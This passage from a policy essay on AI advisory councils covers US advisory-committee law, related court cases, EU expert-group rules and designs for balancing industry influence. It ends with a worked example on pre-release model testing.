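But voters judge a president on many things, and AI may not be high on the list. Ortutay and Sanders reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) that few Americans think either party has an advantage in handling AI, and that 67% disapprove of how Trump has handled it. Trust in government also depends on which party is in power. According to Pew Research Center, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI rose from 54% to 74% between 2024 and 2026,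 when the presidency passed from Biden to Trump. Among Republicans it fell from 70% to 61%. A president's backing may therefore do little to persuade the other party's voters. If the Belgian pattern holds, a fair process would also matter most to those voters.

Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, complains that a few executives and officials are making these decisions in private, without political accountability. Austin cites the 86% in Quinnipiac's poll as evidence that officials have ignored what people want. The figure is decent evidence that the public wants stricter policy, but people might be satisfied if the same officials adopted that policy in private.

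### What distrust might cost

Sargent and colleagues argue that people may resist even a technically sound system of oversight if they distrust whoever runs it. People could resist advice for the same reason. Suppose a developer-dominated council correctly advises that hospitals can safely use a new model to read scans. Patients who suspect a sales pitch might refuse to let the model read theirs, and a health minister who expects bad headlines might wait a year, during which the advice would help nobody.

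Much of this is inference. Experiments provide good evidence that one-sided consultation makes people think worse of the process. The evidence on whether it also makes them reject the decision is mixed. Terwel and colleagues found that it did, but Beyers and Arras found no direct effect. None of these experiments tested whether people who distrusted a process later refused to cooperate.

Public distrust probably matters less when only specialists use the advice. If a council helped Emil Michael draw up a list of incidents that developers must report, he would need the developers to cooperate, but most people would never hear of the list.

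A government can also give up too much accuracy to gain public acceptance. Suppose, as an invented example, that officials can't tell good advice from bad. One council is right 90% of the time, but because the public distrusts it, officials follow only 30% of its advice. A more popular council is right 70% of the time, and officials follow 80% of its advice. Out of 100 recommendations from each council, officials would adopt 27 good and 3 bad ones from the first, and 56 good and 24 bad ones from the second.

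If a bad recommendation does as much harm as a good one does good, the popular council is more useful, by a net 32 to 24. If a bad one does twice that much harm, the distrusted council is more useful, by 21 to 8. Advice on when to release a dangerous model is closer to the second case, because one mistake could outweigh many good decisions.

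## Which rules on membership and procedure make advice more reliable?

A council can ask outsiders what its draft has missed, but a hurried chair may skip that step unless a rule requires it. In the United States, most rules on membership and procedure come from the Federal Advisory Committee Act. Its text, in the U.S. Code's *Federal Advisory Committees* (2022), requires a committee's membership to be "fairly balanced" in light of the points of view represented and the committee's job. Neither the official who appoints the members nor any special interest may influence the advice "inappropriately". The committee must announce its meetings, open them to the public, keep detailed minutes and accept written statements. The public can also read most of its drafts and working papers.

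The Act sets no conflict-of-interest rules, according to ACUS's *Federal Advisory Committee Act*, a federal guide to administrative law. The rules that bind individual experts come from a separate criminal law.

### Groups that can meet in private

The Act doesn't apply to a body made up entirely of full-time or permanent part-time officials, which is presumably why the Super Intelligence Force can meet behind closed doors. Executives could attend its meetings without bringing it under the Act. Critics alleged that energy executives and lobbyists took part in meetings of Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, but in 2005 a federal appeals court held that the task force fell outside the Act because only officials had a vote or a veto.

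Another exemption covers advisory committees that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence sets up or uses, if the director decides that national security prevents them from complying. Jay Clayton, who is both director and chair of the task force, could therefore convene a council of developers through his office and keep its papers from the public.

The rules are less clear for working groups. The Act's definition of an advisory committee includes subcommittees, but the Code of Federal Regulations' *Federal Advisory Committee Management* usually allows a subcommittee to meet in private if it reports only to its parent committee. Subcommittees do most of the work of the President's council, so the public may watch the council approve a text without having heard the arguments that shaped it.

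The Federal Advisory Committee Act still covers a group that advises officials directly, even if it is called a working group. The Energy Department assembled a five-member Climate Working Group, and plaintiffs claimed that it picked the members for their scepticism of climate science, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*. In January 2026 a court declared that the Act covered the group, according to the Climate Litigation Database. *Court Rules Trump Administration’s Secret “Climate Working Group” Violated Federal Law*, by the Environmental Defense Fund, one of the plaintiffs, quotes the court's finding that the group gave policy advice and did not merely "exchange facts or information". The government had released the group's records before the ruling, and the court accepted this as a remedy for the secrecy.

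### Taking a council to court

The best-known AI case concerns the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired it. According to EPIC, a privacy group, the commission opened none of its meetings to the public in its first year. EPIC asked for access and records in September 2019 and sued two weeks later.

In *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the government argued that the commission was an agency and so couldn't also be an advisory committee. It also argued that the 15 members were permanent part-time employees, which would have exempted the commission as if it were a body of officials. Judge Trevor McFadden of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected both arguments. The commission was advisory because it could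 recommend but not decide, even though freedom-of-information law treated it as an agency. Its members were temporary because the commission was temporary, and they fitted its occasional meetings around their day jobs. McFadden quoted an earlier court's warning that the Act would be "rather easy to avoid" if officials could exempt a group by briefly hiring private citizens.

The commission held its first public meeting on 20 July 2020, seven weeks after the ruling, according to EPIC's *AI Commission Holds First Public Meeting* (2020). By then it had also given EPIC thousands of pages. The commission and EPIC settled a year later, according to Bloomberg Law's *Artificial Intelligence Commission Records Dispute Resolved* (2021).

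EPIC won, but the ruling took about eight months. A similar lawsuit over the President's council would probably end long after the task force's February deadline. The case also dealt only with openness. McFadden ordered the commission to comply through a writ of mandamus, which a court can issue only when an official has a clear duty, and "fairly balanced" is much harder to define than an open meeting.

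Courts have disagreed about whether they can judge if an advisory committee is balanced. In 2008 a federal appeals court refused to decide whether industry-heavy trade committees needed members from public health, because the Federal Advisory Committee Act gave it no standard to apply. In 2020 a federal judge found that a presidential commission on policing was unbalanced because every member came from law enforcement. The commission could publish its report only with a notice that the commission had violated the Act.

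A ruling in March 2026 went much further. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had dismissed all 17 members of the committee that recommends vaccines and appointed new ones. The judge found that the new committee was probably not fairly balanced (Georgetown CCF, *Court order presses pause on new ACIP committee*, 2026). He suspended 13 appointments and every vote the new committee had taken (AAI, *Federal Court Blocks U.S. Vaccine Policy Overhaul*, 2026). A government lawyer told an appeals court in October that the ruling had left the committee unable to meet (Raymond, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*, 2026). The ruling may not survive, since one appeals judge couldn't tell what authority it rested on (Law360, *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers*).

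A civil society group would find it harder to sue over the President's council. The medical organisations in the vaccine case could show an injury because Kennedy had removed them from the committee's working groups. A privacy group could not show that injury because it has no place on the President's council. The vaccine committee's recommendations also affect what insurers must cover, as the U.S. District Court (2026) noted, while a report on AI risk has no automatic effect.

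If a group got its case heard, it could compare the council's twelve executives, founders and investors with the policing commission's members. The government might answer that executives suit the council's job, which is to strengthen American leadership in technology. That answer is weaker now that the task force has asked the council to assess risk.

### How European rules treat members

The European Commission's *Horizontal rules on the creation and operation of Commission expert groups* (2016) sort members into five types. Type A members are individuals who must act independently. Type B members are individuals who represent an interest that several organisations share, such as that of consumers. Type C members are organisations, including companies and unions. Types D and E are public authorities.

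Only Type A members must declare their interests, and the Commission publishes the declarations. If officials find a conflict, they can reject the applicant, exclude them from certain discussions, drafting or votes, or appoint them openly as a Type B representative. Members of types B and C must join the EU's lobbying register instead. In the United States, individual experts usually file their disclosures confidentially. If a professor who had co-founded an AI start-up, like Fei-Fei Li, had served as an independent member under the European rules, the public would have learned about the company.

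The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, called the new system more robust and transparent, though the rules do not require members to renew their declarations every year. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained in *The Commission's new rules on Expert Groups* (2016) that big business would still dominate the groups. Both assessments are reasonable, because the rules reveal interests without limiting how many seats any interest can hold. Officials must seek balance only "as far as possible" and can take into account who applied, which favours companies if they send in most of the applications.

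### What each remedy can fix

Researchers have measured few of these remedies directly, so much of the case for them rests on theory or single examples.

| Remedy | Fault it addresses | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recusal | A member's private stake in a decision | Mixed, from drug committees | Lost expertise |
| Balanced seats | Missing facts and one-sided argument | Good for public acceptance, mostly theoretical for accuracy | Slower agreement, token members |
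| Independent chair and secretariat | Slanted agendas and summaries | A few cases | Salaries for skilled staff |
| Published evidence | Claims that nobody can check | Canada's raw data exposed a misleading summary | Risk to trade secrets and security |
| Minority reports | False consensus | Canada's separate reports showed real disagreement | Less pressure to compromise |
| Duty to reply | Officials who ignore advice | Weak | Officials' time, formulaic answers |
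| Funding for groups without technical staff | Critics who can't test a claim | Little beyond proposals | Public money or a levy |

Recusal suits a conflict that affects one or two members. On the President's council, excluding everyone from frontier developers, their investors and their suppliers would leave four people, one of them an academic, to write about model control. The council would also lose the other nine members' knowledge. Europe's option of keeping conflicted members out of the drafting is better here, because an executive could still answer questions about how a test works.

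The chair needs to be independent of the government as well as of industry. In Canada, officials rather than companies smoothed over the disagreements. *Putting collective intelligence to the enforcement of the Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2023) proposed an expert group on platform law in which the Commission and civil society would share the chair and the secretariat. That might stop officials from controlling the agenda alone. But Vergnolle designed the group to help enforce a law against platforms, and gave companies no seats. Developers who sit on a council could fairly object if their opponents ran its secretariat.

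Publishing evidence is probably the most useful way to make advice on frontier AI more reliable and the hardest to apply, because some test results would help criminals or competitors. A council can still publish a list of what each company withheld, why, and whether anyone independent has read it, so that readers at least know which conclusions they have to take on trust.

European rules let members of expert groups who vote against a report, or abstain, attach their reasons. But this right applies only when there is a vote, and the groups normally decide by consensus. If a member gives in after a long argument, the report may not record their objections. ALTER-EU's *How to improve troubled 'Expert Groups'* recommends that groups record minority opinions whenever they exist. An outvoted developer would also benefit from that rule.

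A duty to reply matters less when the reply comes late. The American President has a year to answer a council's public report, and several generations of AI models may have come out by then. A sixty-day deadline would be more useful, although the Dutch cabinet's muted response to its council's advice on AI suggests that a duty to reply can't make ministers act.

Funding could help critics take part on more equal terms. The European rules allow independent individuals to be paid up to €450 a day in exceptional cases, but a union or consumer group that sits as an organisation can claim travel expenses at most. Vergnolle suggested paying experts out of the fees that large platforms already owe their supervisor. A similar levy on frontier developers could pay for an analyst shared by several groups. At €450 a day, 100 days of work would cost €45,000, a trivial sum for a company that spends a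 billion dollars training a model. A public body would have to distribute the money so that developers couldn't choose their critics.

### Three ways to arrange the seats

A mixed council brings together developers, unions, civil society and independent experts. Other members can immediately challenge a developer's doubtful claim, and experiments suggest that people trust this arrangement more. But developers may keep quiet in front of competitors, and members who must agree on a text may drop awkward points to reach a compromise.

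In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative recommended a committee of 15 to 20 experts with no current ties to industry or government. Former employees could join, which would preserve some inside knowledge. Industry and civil society would each have a separate advisory council that would meet at least three times a year and comment on drafts. Each of the committee's working groups could also include up to three experts with industry ties.

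In this design, companies can supply facts without voting on the conclusions. The experts should still question them separately before the industry council meets. Morse and her colleagues expect companies would share more if the meetings were regular, which is plausible but untested. Their proposal would also let each advisory council add a footnote to the report, but only if its members agreed unanimously. Requiring unanimity seems too strict, because a single developer could stop all the others from admitting a problem.

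The proposal gives governments more power over the text. A council of 40 countries would approve the report and could rewrite the experts' words by a two-thirds vote, so 27 countries could overrule the scientists. Morse and her colleagues thought this would win political support faster than the consensus that climate reports require. It also means that experts free of industry ties could still lose an argument to governments that want to protect their own companies. (The UN chose a different design.)

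A self-regulatory organisation would rely most on the companies. Vinh Nguyen, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, suggests starting with the six companies behind the White House accord. A second class of members would include government laboratories, public-interest groups, and banks and health-care companies that use frontier AI. These members would advise on the standards and, if the companies rejected their requests, could object publicly or appeal to an overseer designated by the task force. A national laboratory or similar centre would help choose security measures, and civil society would nominate one organisation to name the worst harms to society.

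Nguyen's proposal is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the stockbrokers' organisation, but the comparison is weaker than it looks. FINRA's public-interest directors vote and outnumber its industry directors, while Nguyen's outside members would mostly advise and complain. Most brokers must belong to FINRA by law, and the Securities and Exchange Commission can reject its rules and overturn its penalties. An AI company could stay out of Nguyen's body, as Microsoft and Amazon stayed out of the accord. Two or three companies could also dominate the body much more easily, because it would have only six core members.

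In 2009 FINRA's own review found that it had missed several chances to investigate Allen Stanford's multibillion-dollar fraud, so having public directors does not guarantee that staff will follow up a warning. Critics also object that FINRA, a private body, holds too much government power. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped it from expelling a brokerage until the Securities and Exchange Commission had reviewed the decision. An AI version would need a law behind it to punish anyone credibly, and Nguyen expects the task force to consider whether such a law is needed.

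For advice on frontier risks, the Oxford structure looks the safest of the three, provided the experts have access to the evidence. Without it, they will depend on whatever the industry council chooses to tell them. Self-regulation makes more sense for technical details, such as the format of an incident report, once the government has decided what companies must report.

### An example: should developers have to test models before release?

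Suppose a minister asks whether developers should have to test their most capable models for dangerous abilities before release. The procedure below for answering uses parts of all these rules and takes 17 weeks, one day less than the 120 days the American task force has.

| Weeks | Task | Who does it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Settle the question | Officials, after inviting comments | The question and the comments |
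| 3–6 | Supply facts | Each developer separately, plus companies that use AI, unions and civil society | Signed statements and a list of what each left out |
| 7–11 | Check the facts | Government testers or outside evaluators | Methods and error rates |
| 12–14 | Set out the options | A panel without industry ties | A draft with its assumptions |
| 15–17 | Challenge and revise | Industry and civil society councils, then the panel | Their comments, the final report and any dissents |

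The developers know how long their tests take, what the tests cost and how much a model changes shortly before release. Hospitals know how a delay would harm their patients. A union may know whether testers feel free to report bad results. Two panel members with security clearance read anything too sensitive to publish, and the panel states in its report which conclusions depend on that material.

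Suppose one developer says that the test takes 30 days and mostly blocks harmless models. The evaluators try it on 20 models known to be dangerous and 40 known to be harmless. The test takes 12 days. It correctly flags 18 of the dangerous models (90%) and wrongly flags 4 of the harmless ones (10%). (These numbers are invented.)

Whether that is good enough depends on how common dangerous models are. If 10 of the next 100 models are dangerous, the test will catch about 9 of them and hold up 9 harmless ones. If only one is dangerous, the test will probably catch it but will hold up about 10 harmless ones. A safety group would quote the first case, and a developer would quote the second. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, so the panel should publish both.

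The panel can work out these numbers, but it has no special authority to decide how many harmless models are worth delaying to stop a dangerous one. The minister should make that choice and explain it publicly within 60 days. If the minister requires the test, officials can record how long it takes in practice and who told them it would take 30 days.
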